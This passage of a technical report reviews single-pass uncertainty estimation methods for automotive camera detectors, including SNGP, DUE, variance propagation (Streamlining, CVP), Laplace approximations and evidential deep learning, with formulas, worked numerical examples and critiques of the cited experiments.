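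According to Liu and colleagues (2022), Smith and colleagues (2021) concluded that, under mild assumptions, residual networks approximately preserve distances only for the low-frequency part of an image, which contains broad areas of light and color but not fine detail. If this holds for driving images, an SNGP head should respond more reliably to fog or nightfall than to an unusual object a few pixels wide.

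Spectral normalization may still help where it can control the norm precisely. The 2020 paper tested it on a language model that had to recognize requests outside its 150 known categories, applying the bound to a single fully connected layer with $c = 0.95$. Adding it to the Gaussian process head raised the OOD detection AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969 and cut the ECE from 0.075 to 0.014. These results come from one text dataset, so they are weak evidence for camera perception. For a convolutional detector, it makes sense to add the Gaussian process head first and keep spectral normalization only if it improves results on held-out scenes.

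Another problem is that these papers formally define distance awareness by an input's average distance from all the training data, which can fail to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Suppose half the training features are at 0 and half at 10. Points at 0, 5 and 10 all have an average distance of 5, yet only the point at 5 is unfamiliar. A Gaussian process head with a suitable length scale still gives the point at 5 a higher variance, because its variance depends on the nearest examples.

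### DUE: learned reference points

Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), which van Amersfoort and colleagues published in 2021, also puts a Gaussian process on a spectrally normalized backbone. It replaces the random cosines with inducing points, a small set of positions in feature space that stand in for the training data. Training adjusts these positions along with the network, so DUE needs no separate pass to build a precision matrix.

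The head compares each new feature vector only with the inducing points. With 100 points and 256 features, the distances take about 26,000 multiply-adds and the variance about 10,000, compared with about a million for SNGP. The segmentation map would need 1.2 billion multiply-adds if all classes shared the points and the variance, and more if each class had its own.

In a one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues (2022), however, a Gaussian process with inducing points did not return to an average of zero away from the data, and its predictions there depended on where the points lay. They note that a more modern version may fix this. They also consider DUE too computationally demanding for tasks with very many classes, such as ImageNet, though this is less of a concern for a detector with ten classes. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUE's OOD detection among the best of the methods that need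 little computation.

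## Propagating variance through the network analytically

SNGP and DUE treat the backbone's weights as certain. Other methods give every weight a probability distribution. These methods usually draw random weights many times, run the network with each draw and measure the spread of the outputs. Variance propagation replaces the draws with formulas that compute the mean and variance of each layer's activations from those of its inputs. One pass then approximates the average and spread that many samples would give.

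### The rule for linear layers

A unit in a linear layer computes $y=\sum_i w_i x_i + b$. If the weights, inputs and bias are all independent of one another, its mean and variance are

$$\mu_y=\sum_i \mu_{w_i}\mu_{x_i}+\mu_b$$

$$\sigma_y^2=\sum_i\left[(\sigma_{w_i}^2+\mu_{w_i}^2)\,\sigma_{x_i}^2+\sigma_{w_i}^2\mu_{x_i}^2\right]+\sigma_b^2$$

Take a unit with two inputs and no bias:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Total |
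|---|---|---|---|
| Input mean and variance | 1 and 0.1 | 2 and 0.2 | |
| Weight mean and variance | 0.5 and 0.01 | −0.3 and 0.01 | |
| Contribution to the output mean | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Contribution to the output variance | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.096 |

Of the output variance, 0.050 comes from the uncertain weights alone, 0.043 from the uncertain inputs alone and 0.003 from the two together.

Convolutions follow the same rule, which can be computed with three ordinary convolutions: one for the means, one that multiplies the input variances by $\sigma_w^2+\mu_w^2$, and one that multiplies the squared input means by $\sigma_w^2$. So a layer with uncertain weights needs about three times the usual arithmetic. If the weights are fixed, the last convolution drops out and the layer needs only twice the usual arithmetic.

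### Passing a mean and variance through a ReLU

After most linear layers comes a nonlinear activation function. The most common one in vision networks is the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The first-order or delta rule replaces the activation function $g$ with its tangent at the mean:

$$\mu_y=g(\mu_x),\qquad \sigma_y^2=g'(\mu_x)^2\,\sigma_x^2$$

The unit above has a mean of −0.1, where the ReLU is flat, so the delta rule returns a mean and variance of 0. But with a standard deviation of 0.31, the unit would be positive in about 37% of random draws.

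If the input is Gaussian, the ReLU's output has an exact mean and variance. Let $r=\mu_x/\sigma_x$ be the input's mean measured in standard deviations, $\Phi$ the cumulative normal curve and $\phi$ the normal density. Then

$$\mu_y=\sigma_x\,[\,r\,\Phi(r)+\phi(r)\,],\qquad \sigma_y^2=\sigma_x^2\,\Phi(r)-\mu_y(\mu_y-\mu_x)$$

For the example, these give a mean of 0.08 and a variance of 0.021. The delta rule can also overestimate the variance. If the unit's mean were +0.1 instead, the delta rule would pass on the full variance of 0.096, while the exact value is 0.046.

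The exact rule lets uncertainty in early layers change the prediction, but the delta rule does not, because its output mean does not depend on the variance. A network that uses the delta rule throughout therefore computes the same means as the mean network, in which every weight is set to its mean.

### Replacing dropout samples

Early work on vision networks used variance propagation to imitate MC dropout. The weights stay fixed, and all the variance comes from the dropout layers. If a layer drops each unit with probability $p$, an activation with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ leaves it with

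$$\text{mean}=(1-p)\,\mu,\qquad \text{variance}=(1-p)\,\sigma^2+p(1-p)\,\mu^2$$

With $p=0.3$, an activation of exactly 2 has a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.84 after dropout. Many libraries also divide the surviving activations by $1-p$, which makes the mean 2 and the variance 1.71. The formula therefore has to match the library.

*Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (Postels, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to road scenes. In principle, the method needs the covariance between every pair of activations. A layer with 64 channels at 360 × 480 pixels has 11 million activations, so its covariance matrix would have 122 trillion entries. For images, Postels and colleagues kept only the variances and treated the activations as independent.

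Their segmentation test used Bayesian SegNet, a network with dropout, on the CamVid road-scene dataset. With dropout just before the final layer, they also tested the response to unfamiliar objects by training one network on all classes and another without pedestrians and cyclists. The relative increase in average uncertainty was largest for the two missing classes. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it compares two networks and does not measure how well one network's uncertainty map would pick out the pedestrians in a scene.

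When dropout was deep inside the network, the propagated variance was far too small. On average it differed from the variance of 50 samples by 93.7% of the sampled value. Even so, the most uncertain pixels were wrong about as often under both methods, so the propagated variance was still useful for ranking pixels by uncertainty. In a second task, estimating depth from single KITTI images, the propagated standard deviation grew with the depth error, much as the sampled one did.

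In *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation*, Brach, Sick and Dürr (2020) combined the dropout rule with the linear rule and the exact ReLU moments. They tested small, fully connected networks on nine regression datasets, such as house prices and concrete strength. The results were close to those of MC dropout on eight datasets, but on the other, which describes ship propulsion, the propagated distribution fitted the test data clearly worse.

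Both papers report large speedups over sampling, but their sampling runs used 10,000 draws, which no vehicle would run. Brach and colleagues needed about 0.04 seconds per test set, compared with 2 to 31 seconds for sampling, and Postels and colleagues (2019) report 0.06 seconds against 3 to 5. On the house-price data, Postels and colleagues found that propagation with the full covariance matrix was faster than sampling only when sampling used more than about 175 draws, so sampling with ten draws would have been faster. Propagation without covariances takes much less computation, and it is the version that matters for cameras.

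### Streamlining: using any Gaussian weight distribution

With dropout, the designer sets the amount of noise by hand. In *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024) instead start from any Gaussian distribution over the weights and treat propagation as a separate step. The distribution can come from a Laplace approximation, fitted after training as in an SNGP head, or from variational inference, which learns a variance for each weight during training.

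Their method, known as Streamlining, uses the linear rule and the delta rule. It also covers transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and use attention to decide how much each patch should draw on the others. Attention compares a query from one patch with the keys of all patches, turns the results into attention weights with a softmax, and averages the patches' values using those weights. Streamlining computes the attention weights from the means alone and lets only the values carry variance. If the attention weights form a matrix $A$, the output variance is

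$$\sigma_y^2=(A\odot A)\,\sigma_V^2$$

where $A\odot A$ squares each entry and $\sigma_V^2$ holds the variances of the values. At the end, the method multiplies the output variance by one number fitted on held-out data.

For image classification, Li and colleagues treated only some layers in the last two blocks of a vision transformer as uncertain. On CIFAR-100 with a Laplace approximation, their method had an ECE of 0.017, compared with 0.114 when drawing 50 samples. They describe fitting a scaling number only for their own method, so some of the improvement probably comes from this extra calibration. They also fine-tuned a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Its predictions were clearly more uncertain on those images, but they show this only in a plot and give no AUROC.

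### Calibrated Variance Propagation

Multiplying every variance by the same number can improve calibration without much improving how predictions are ranked by uncertainty. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade et al., 2026) identifies this weakness in Streamlining and proposes Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP). CVP replaces the delta rule with exact or closely approximated moments for each activation function, adds a new rule for normalization layers and rescales the variance at several depths. It takes its weight distributions from IVON, a training algorithm that learns a mean and a variance for each weight using about as much compute as ordinary training. A company with a finished detector would have to retrain it with IVON, since the experiments cover no other source of weight distributions.

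#### The normalization rule

Layer normalization, which most transformers use, subtracts the average of a layer's $D$ activations from each of them and divides by their standard deviation $s$. A learned scale and shift follow. The division makes the layer nonlinear, because $s$ depends on the uncertain activations. Streamlining computes $s^2$ from the means alone. CVP uses its expected value:

$$\mathbb E[s^2(x)]=s^2(\mu_x)+\left(1-\frac1D\right)\bar\sigma_x^2$$

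Here $\bar\sigma_x^2$ is the average variance of the activations. Treating it as a constant makes the layer linear, so the ordinary rule applies.

Suppose four activations have means of 1, −1, 1 and −1, and each has a variance of 1. The means alone give $s^2=1$, while the expected value is 1.75. Leaving out the learned scale and shift, the two rules give:

| | Output means | Output variance | Mean square of the outputs |
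|---|---|---|---|
| $s^2$ from the means alone | ±1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Expected $s^2$ | ±0.76 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

Normalized activations always have a mean square of 1, so the result in the first row is impossible. Using the expected value corrects this and also moves the means toward zero when the inputs are uncertain.

Many convolutional detectors instead use batch normalization, which at run time usually scales and shifts each channel by stored constants. The linear rule is exact for this operation, so these detectors gain less from the new rule.

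#### Scaling at each depth

Small errors accumulate from layer to layer. CVP therefore multiplies the variance by a fitted factor before activation functions and normalization layers, where the variance is about to affect the means. Wieczorek and colleagues fit these factors on held-out data for ten epochs with the rest of the network frozen, which amounts to temperature scaling inside the network. At the output, the factors were above 100 for one network and below 0.1 for another. Variances that need such large corrections are better read as scores than as literal variances.

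Across six benchmarks, CVP's average coverage at a risk of 0.5% was 19.1%. It fell to 16.3% with Streamlining's normalization rule, 17.4% with the delta rule and 16.6% with a single scaling number at the output.

Li and colleagues had found the opposite about activation functions. On small image datasets, the delta rule beat exact moments by a wide margin, with an ECE of 0.027 against 0.498 on handwritten digits. A likely explanation is that exact moments let a badly scaled variance distort the prediction, whereas the delta rule computes the prediction without using the variance. The CVP experiments are consistent with this explanation, because without the scaling inside the network, average accuracy fell from 78.8% to 78.3%, slightly below Streamlining's 78.4%. An engineer who adopts exact moments should therefore also fit the scaling factors.

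#### Results on ImageNet

The table shows CVP's results on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a convolutional network that many detectors also use as a backbone. Times are multiples of the time for one sampled run, all other figures are percentages, and the ± values are standard errors over five training runs.

| | Time | Accuracy | Coverage at 0.5% risk | Coverage at 1% risk | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
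| Mean network | 1.0 | 77.2 | 7.1 ± 1.0 | 23.7 ± 0.2 | 3.48 |
| Mean network, temperature scaling | 1.0 | 77.2 | 10.2 ± 0.5 | 23.5 ± 0.2 | 1.34 |
| Two samples | 2.0 | 76.4 | 9.6 ± 0.5 | 22.2 ± 0.2 | 1.18 |
| Four samples | 4.0 | 76.9 | 10.3 ± 0.5 | 23.0 ± 0.2 | 1.60 |
| Streamlining | 2.6 | 77.2 | 10.1 ± 0.5 | 23.3 ± 0.2 | 1.43 |
| CVP | 2.9 | 77.5 | 10.8 ± 0.5 | 23.8 ± 0.3 | 1.40 |

CVP reaches 10.8% coverage, compared with 7.1% for the mean network and 10.2% for temperature scaling, which requires no extra computation. The difference between CVP and temperature scaling is within the standard errors. Coverage at such a low risk also depends on very few mistakes, since 7.1% coverage keeps 710 of 10,000 images, of which at most three can be wrong. At a risk of 1%, CVP and the plain mean network are practically equal. For this network, temperature scaling is the better choice when computation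 is limited.

Transformers gained more from CVP. On CIFAR-100, a vision transformer with CVP reached 45.1% coverage at 0.5% risk, compared with 39.2% for the mean network and 37.4% after temperature scaling. CVP required 2.6 times as much computation as one sample, while using four samples gave 44.9% coverage. When answering questions about photographs, ViLT, a small transformer, reached 10.8% coverage with CVP, up from 2.4%. Transformer-based detectors might benefit similarly, but Wieczorek and colleagues did not test detection or segmentation.

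They did not test CVP under distribution shift either, and leave OOD detection to future work. The scaling numbers come from familiar images and may not fit in fog, where the variances can differ in size. The timings come from compiled code running on A100 data-center GPUs. Even if the factor of 2.9 held on a car's computer, the illustrative detector would narrowly miss its deadline. CVP also roughly doubles the memory for weights and activations.

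### Treating only the last layer as uncertain

Keeping the backbone's weights fixed avoids most of that extra computation. Its activations then have no variance, so it runs as usual, and the extra arithmetic starts only at the first uncertain layer. In the illustrative detector, which has an 11 ms backbone and a 1 ms head, propagating variance through only the head gives a total of about $11+3\times1=14$ ms. That fits even the half-share budget, but sampling the head ten times would exceed it.

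The simplest version treats only the final linear layer as uncertain. In a last-layer Laplace approximation, the engineer trains the network normally and then computes the covariance of the final weights as for an SNGP head, with the features $h$ in place of the random cosines. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights for one output, that output has the variance

$$v(x)=h^\top\Sigma\,h$$

The only approximation in this formula is the Gaussian for the weights, because no nonlinear layer lies between the uncertain weights and the logit. In the worked unit, fixed inputs of 1 and 2 would leave a variance of $0.01\times1+0.01\times4=0.05$. The closed-form conversion used with SNGP can then turn the logit's mean and variance into a probability.

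With 256 features, the covariance matrix takes up 262 KB at 32-bit precision, and computing each variance takes about 66,000 multiply-adds. The total is 59 million multiply-adds for 900 candidate objects with one shared matrix, and 2.1 billion for a 128 × 256 segmentation map. Computing the map's variances would take about 0.8 ms at Orin's 32-bit peak, compared with 13 ms for a full SNGP head.

The saving comes with a weaker measure of distance. Doubling all the features quadruples the variance, and features close to zero always give a small variance, however unfamiliar the object is. The full matrix can still detect unusual combinations of features, but it cannot make up for feature collapse, because inputs with identical features always get the same variance.

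### Adding uncertainty to a trained detector

A Laplace approximation needs no retraining, which appeals to a company that has already tested and approved its detector. Going beyond the last layer takes another approximation. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, replace the network with its tangent around the trained weights $\theta^*$:

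$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta^*)+J(x)(\theta-\theta^*),\qquad \text{covariance}=J(x)\,\Sigma_\theta\,J(x)^\top$$

The matrix $J$ contains the change in each output per unit change in each weight, and $\Sigma_\theta$ is the covariance of the weights. Immer and colleagues argue that the usual way of computing a Laplace approximation already assumes this linearized network, so predictions should use it too. Doing so fixed a common problem in which predictions sampled from the Laplace approximation fit poorly. Linearized prediction also leaves the mean output unchanged, so a detector would keep its original boxes.

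For the final linear layer, $J$ consists of the features. For deeper layers, the usual calculation needs one backward pass per output number, and a detector has many outputs. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the computation time for CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector, on nuScenes. Each box has nine numbers for position, size, heading and velocity. Scenes averaged 97 boxes, so the calculation took about 876 backward passes and 10,636 ms per scene.

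They replace the backward passes with a sampling method:

1. Draw a random change to the weights of the box heads from the Laplace approximation.
2. Multiply the change by a very small number $\varepsilon$, add it to the weights and run the detector.
3. Subtract the original box values from the new ones and divide by $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat this ten times and compute the covariance of the results for each box.

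This method took 542 ms, about the same as the 525 ms for ten MC dropout runs. It evaluates the network eleven times, so it is not a single-pass method. If only the head's weights change, the backbone could run once and all eleven evaluations could reuse its features. The illustrative detector would then need $11+11\times1=22$ ms.

The quality of the estimates is hard to judge. The method marked 40% of inaccurate boxes as uncertain, compared with 14% for the backward-pass version and 9% for MC dropout, with accuracy defined by overlap with the true box. The method is a faster way to calculate the same covariance as the backward-pass version, so their results should have been roughly the same. The 40% figure also fell to 1% when $\varepsilon$ was raised from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more accurate derivative, but if the detector ran at 32-bit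 precision, rounding errors may have affected the result, because neighboring numbers near 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart. The experiments also include no distribution shift.

For a strict single-pass method, an engineer can limit the uncertainty to the final linear layer and use the closed-form formula. Many detectors predict the logarithm of a box's width, and the delta method converts the uncertainty to pixels. If the predicted width is 100 pixels and its logarithm has a variance of 0.01, the standard deviation is $100\times\sqrt{0.01}=10$ pixels.

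### Where the approximation fails

Independence between activations is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose two activations are copies of one uncertain value with a variance of 1. Their sum has a variance of 4 and their difference a variance of 0, but assuming independence gives 2 for both. Residual connections create correlated activations in every block, because the shortcut and the correction both depend on the same input. If that input has a variance of 1 and the correction is −0.5 times the input, the true output variance is 0.25, but assuming independence gives 1.25. Li and colleagues identify this assumption as potentially harmful.

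Convolutions also correlate errors across positions. Each random draw of a filter's weights applies to the whole image, so its error tends to push many positions in the same direction. The diagonal rule treats these errors as independent. For a 224 × 224 pixel input, ResNet-50 averages 49 positions before its final layer. The rule therefore divides their average variance by 49, although averaging would not reduce a fully shared error at all.

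Errors also multiply with depth. If each of 50 layers loses 5% of the variance, only about 8% remains at the end. Scaling factors can restore the average variance, but they apply the same correction to every image, so an image with unusually strong correlations still gets the wrong value.

In transformers, both Streamlining and CVP compute attention weights from means and treat them as fixed, which omits another source of uncertainty. Suppose a query gives equal weight to two image regions with values of 10 and 0, so its output is 5. If random draws of the network's weights shifted the attention to 90% and 10%, favoring each region equally often, the output would be either 9 or 1, with a variance of 16. With attention fixed at 50% each and no uncertainty in the values, the propagated variance is zero. In a detector, this could hide uncertainty about which part of the image an object occupies.

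Exact propagation would give the same result as drawing infinitely many samples from the chosen weight distribution. If MC dropout understates uncertainty far from the training data, an exact formula for MC dropout will too. When the weights are independent, the variance that a layer's weights add depends on the size of each activation but not on whether the combination of activations is unusual. A diagonal covariance in an SNGP head has a similar limitation.

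An engineer can tell these two kinds of failure apart before deployment by running the sampled network offline on clear and foggy scenes, with perhaps 200 draws per image. If the sampled spread rises in fog but the propagated variance does not, the propagation rules are causing the failure, and sampling the head may work better. If neither rises, the engineer needs a different weight distribution or a different method.

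## Predicting evidence directly from the output layer

Evidential deep learning trains a network so that its output layer produces a distribution over the class probabilities. Each weight has a single value, whereas variance propagation needs a probability distribution over the weights. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the version for classification. For each class, the network outputs a non-negative number called the evidence, which represents how strongly the image supports that class.

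### From evidence to probabilities

With $K$ classes and evidence $e_1,\dots,e_K$, the calculation is

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1,\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}$$

The $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. The distribution's average is $p_k$, and a larger $S$ concentrates it more tightly around that average. The vacuity $u$ is the "don't know" share of the prediction. The table covers the four kinds of case that *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) illustrates for three classes.

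| Evidence for car, pedestrian, cyclist | $S$ | Probability of car | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0, 0 | 15 | 0.87 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 |

A softmax could not separate the last two rows, because it outputs only the probabilities, which are the same in both. The vacuity distinguishes an object that resembles all three classes from one that resembles none.

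The car's 0.87 in the first row is the sum of $12/15 = 0.8$ from the evidence and a third of the remaining 0.2. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) writes this as $p_k = e_k/S + u\,a_k$, where the base rate $a_k$ is the share of the vacuity $u$ that goes to class $k$, usually $1/K$ for every class.

High confidence takes a lot of evidence. With three classes, a probability of 0.9 requires evidence of 17 for the leading class, and 0.99 requires 197.

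### The loss and the penalty on misleading evidence

Sensoy and colleagues train the network on the squared error, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. With $y_k = 1$ for the correct class and 0 for the others, this works out to

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k-p_k)^2+\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

The first term is the error of the average prediction and the second is the variance of the distribution. Evidence of (12, 0, 0) gives a loss of 0.04 if the object is a car and 1.64 if it is a pedestrian. Zero evidence gives 0.83 in both cases, so it is the better output when the network would otherwise be wrong.

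This loss alone leaves some evidence for wrong classes in place, as long as the correct class has more. Sensoy and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

$$\lambda_t\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr]$$

Here $\tilde\alpha$ is $\alpha$ with the correct class's entry set to 1, which removes that class's evidence. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the resulting distribution is from the one with zero evidence. For evidence (12, 0, 0), the penalty is 0 if the object is a car and 2.73 if it is a pedestrian. The penalty's weight $\lambda_t$ rises from 0.1 in the first epoch to 1 in the tenth, because a strong penalty at the start could push the network to assign zero evidence to images it would later learn to classify.

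Sensoy and colleagues kept the evidence from going negative with a ReLU, whose slope is zero for negative inputs. If all of an image's outputs are negative, the image has zero evidence and contributes nothing to the next training step. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) uses softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU whose slope is never zero. It also averages the cross-entropy instead of the squared error. Sensoy and colleagues had tried this but found that it produced excessive evidence and less stable training.

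Their own experiments used small networks on handwritten digits and on five of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The evidential network classified 99.3% of the digits correctly, compared with 99.4% for a softmax network, and 83% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 76%. On unfamiliar images, its predictions had higher entropy than those of the other methods, including an ensemble. That comparison covered only unfamiliar images, so a network that was uncertain about everything would also have done well.

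### Evidence for box coordinates

Deep evidential regression, which Amini and colleagues proposed in 2020, applies the same idea to continuous values. For each coordinate the head outputs four numbers: the predicted value $\gamma$ and three positive numbers $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Together they set a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which describes how plausible each combination of mean and variance is for the coordinate. The two parts of the uncertainty are

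$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{\beta}{(\alpha-1)\,\nu}$$

Suppose the head predicts the left edge of a car at pixel 312 with $\nu=4$, $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=8$. The aleatoric variance is 4, a standard deviation of 2 pixels, and the epistemic variance is 1, a standard deviation of 1 pixel. The training loss measures how well the resulting distribution fits the labeled position and adds a penalty for high evidence where the error is large.

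### Almost no extra computation

The only change to a classifier's network is replacing the softmax with a ReLU or similar function. Computing the vacuity then takes one sum and one division per object, or about 9,000 additions for 900 candidates with ten classes. The illustrative detector would still take about 12 ms.

Evidential regression needs 16 outputs per box instead of four. With 256 features and a linear output layer, the extra outputs take about 3,000 multiply-adds per candidate, or 2.8 million for 900 candidates. An SNGP head needs about 0.9 billion multiply-adds for its variances alone.

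The method is attractive for small chips because it stores only one set of weights, unlike an ensemble, and needs no covariance matrix. It also uses only operations that nearly every accelerator supports. The expense is in development, because the company has to train the detector with the new loss and test it again.

### What goes wrong in a detector

A classifier learns from one label per image, but a detector classifies thousands of locations. In the single-shot detector (SSD), every cell of several feature maps predicts four box coordinates, a score for each class and one for background, as netidee describes. If 20 of 8,000 locations in an image match an object, 99.75% of the detector's training labels are "background", and it has few examples from which to learn evidence for the other classes.

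The loss of precision can be large. netidee's *Evidential Deep Learning Tested on the Single-Shot Detector* (January 2025) reports that an SSD with a small MobileNetV2 backbone achieved a mean average precision of 36.7% on the Oxford Town Centre dataset, but only 26.7% with a Dirichlet output. It attributes the drop to the difficulty of gathering evidence for the many shapes, sizes and positions that objects can have.

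The probability formula may be another cause. If a detector has only two classes, pedestrian and background, zero evidence gives each a probability of 0.5. A patch of pavement with no evidence for either class would then rank above a faint pedestrian with a score of 0.4. Changing the base rates could correct this. With base rates of 0.01 for pedestrian and 0.99 for background, zero evidence gives a pedestrian score of 0.01, while the vacuity stays at 1. The change would need testing, since it could also hide unfamiliar objects.

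The project first replaced the Dirichlet output distribution with a Beta distribution, following a 2025 design for transformer-based detectors whose developers argue that it copes better with unbalanced classes. A Beta distribution represents the evidence for and against a single class, much as a sigmoid scores each class separately. Precision rose only to 28.6%. The project then moved from SSD to YOLO11, and its final comparison included an evidential head.

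These results come from one small detector and one dataset. They measure only precision, so they do not show whether the uncertainty estimates were good enough to justify losing eight to ten points.

Vacuity may be misleading even when a detector keeps its precision. If deer appear in the training images without labels, the network learns to treat them as background. It can then produce strong evidence for background when another deer appears, so the car receives neither a bounding box nor an uncertainty warning.

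### Why labels do not determine the evidence

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training set grows. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that evidential training does not ensure this, and uses a coin toss to explain why. The network has to predict a distribution over the coin's probability of heads, but each label records only one toss, so the data do not show how wide the distribution should be.

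Without a penalty, any spread increases the loss. In the formula above, raising $S$ while keeping the probabilities the same always shrinks the variance term. The best output is therefore a probability of 0.6 with unlimited evidence, whether the data are three heads in five tosses or 3,000 heads in 5,000.

A penalty can keep the evidence finite, but its weight then determines how much evidence the network predicts. Suppose the network cannot tell apart the images in a group, of which 90% show cars and 10% show pedestrians. The average loss over the group depends on these percentages and the penalty but not on the number of images, so the best output is the same for a hundred images as for a hundred thousand.

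Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derived that output exactly for several common versions of the loss. If $\eta_k$ is the true share of class $k$ among such images and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, training pushes the network toward

$$\alpha_k = 1+\frac{\eta_k}{\lambda},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad u=\frac{K}{K+1/\lambda}$$

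For the group above, with cyclist as a third class that never occurs, this gives:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Total evidence | Probability of car | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

The penalty weight changes the class probabilities as well as the vacuity. Shen and colleagues found that the epistemic uncertainty on real images stayed almost constant as they enlarged the training set, although accuracy rose.

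The formula assumes a penalty on all evidence, whereas Sensoy and colleagues exempt the correct class. The exemption does not solve the problem, because nothing limits the evidence for images that always have the same label. That evidence can keep growing with longer training, even if there are only a few such images.

Some details of the original argument are weaker than its conclusion. According to Shen and colleagues, the proofs by Bengs and colleagues mishandle the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point. In the simulations by Bengs and colleagues, uncertainty did fall with more tosses. After 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, it was 1.6 with a penalty weight of 0.1 and 4.9 with a weight of 10, on a scale where complete ignorance is about 10. The results depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by the weight, which suggests that the simulations applied the penalty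 once to the whole dataset. Evidential training applies it to every example, so the penalty's influence does not fade as the dataset grows.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary small network on 100 freshly drawn datasets and used the directly measured spread of its predictions as a reference for evidential networks. The evidential networks' distributions differed substantially from this reference, especially where there were no training data, and changing the penalty weight did not fix this. The paper describes the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples.

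Regression has the same problem, and the earlier example shows it. The loss without the penalty depends on $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and the combination $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. Different values of $\nu$ and $\beta$ can therefore fit the labels equally well:

| $\nu$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

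The labels determine the total variance of 5 but not how it is split. Which of the three rows results depends only on the penalty and the random starting weights, so an engineer can use the total but not the split.

### Which uses survive the objection

One defense starts from subjective logic, the theory behind the method. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) presents it as an extension of probability that can express "I don't know", in which every opinion corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution. The theory explains how to interpret a given amount of evidence but does not show that training produces the right amount, which the critics dispute.

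A more practical defense, which Jürgens and colleagues accept, is that many applications only need vacuity to rank inputs. If an unfamiliar object has a higher vacuity than a familiar one, a threshold can separate them whatever the values mean. Shen and colleagues likewise consider evidential networks usable as OOD detectors. In their CIFAR-10 tests, smaller penalty weights gave better OOD detection. By their formula, a weight of 0.0001 corresponds to a vacuity of about 0.001 on every familiar image, so vacuity works as an OOD score but does not measure how much the network has left to learn.

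The objection therefore applies most directly to calibration. A vacuity of 0.2 does not correspond to a 20% probability of any event, and a threshold chosen for one penalty weight may not suit another. The class probabilities also depend on the weight, but an engineer can check them against held-out labels and correct them.

The objection does not rule out using the method for OOD detection or error ranking, but that does not mean the method does either well. The loss includes no unfamiliar images, so it does not force their evidence to be low, and after feature collapse a deer gets the same evidence as the object it resembles. The formula also implies that vacuity is the same for all familiar inputs, whether clear or ambiguous, so vacuity would not help rank errors among them. Real networks will not match the formula exactly, but class probabilities are the safer choice for ranking boxes.

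In tests on ImageNet classification, Hofman and colleagues found evidential methods among the worst at OOD detection (recognizing images from other datasets) and worse than an ordinary network at choosing which predictions to withhold. In ImageNet tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, the two methods that ranked errors best were evidential, but they lost that lead when the comparison required similar accuracy. The number of classes may explain part of this, because a probability of 0.9 takes evidence of 80 with ten classes but 8,990 with a thousand. A driving detector with ten classes could do better, so a test on the actual task would be more informative than either benchmark.

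An engineer can also keep the Dirichlet output and change the training target. Shen and colleagues trained several networks on random subsets of the data, then distilled them into one evidential network that learned to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This network's epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, and both OOD detection and error ranking improved, most clearly on CIFAR-100. Training the extra networks takes more compute, but the car still runs only one network.

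## Replacing an ensemble with one network

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble indicates how wide an evidential network's predicted distribution should be, which labels do not. But a car's computer is rarely fast enough to run every member on every frame. Instead, an engineer can train one network to imitate the ensemble, let the members share most of a single pass, or run one member per frame and compare the results over time.

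### What the average leaves out

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another model or an ensemble, the teacher. When the teacher is an ensemble, the student usually learns to match the average of its members' probabilities. After training, the car runs only the student, which takes no longer to run than an ordinary network.

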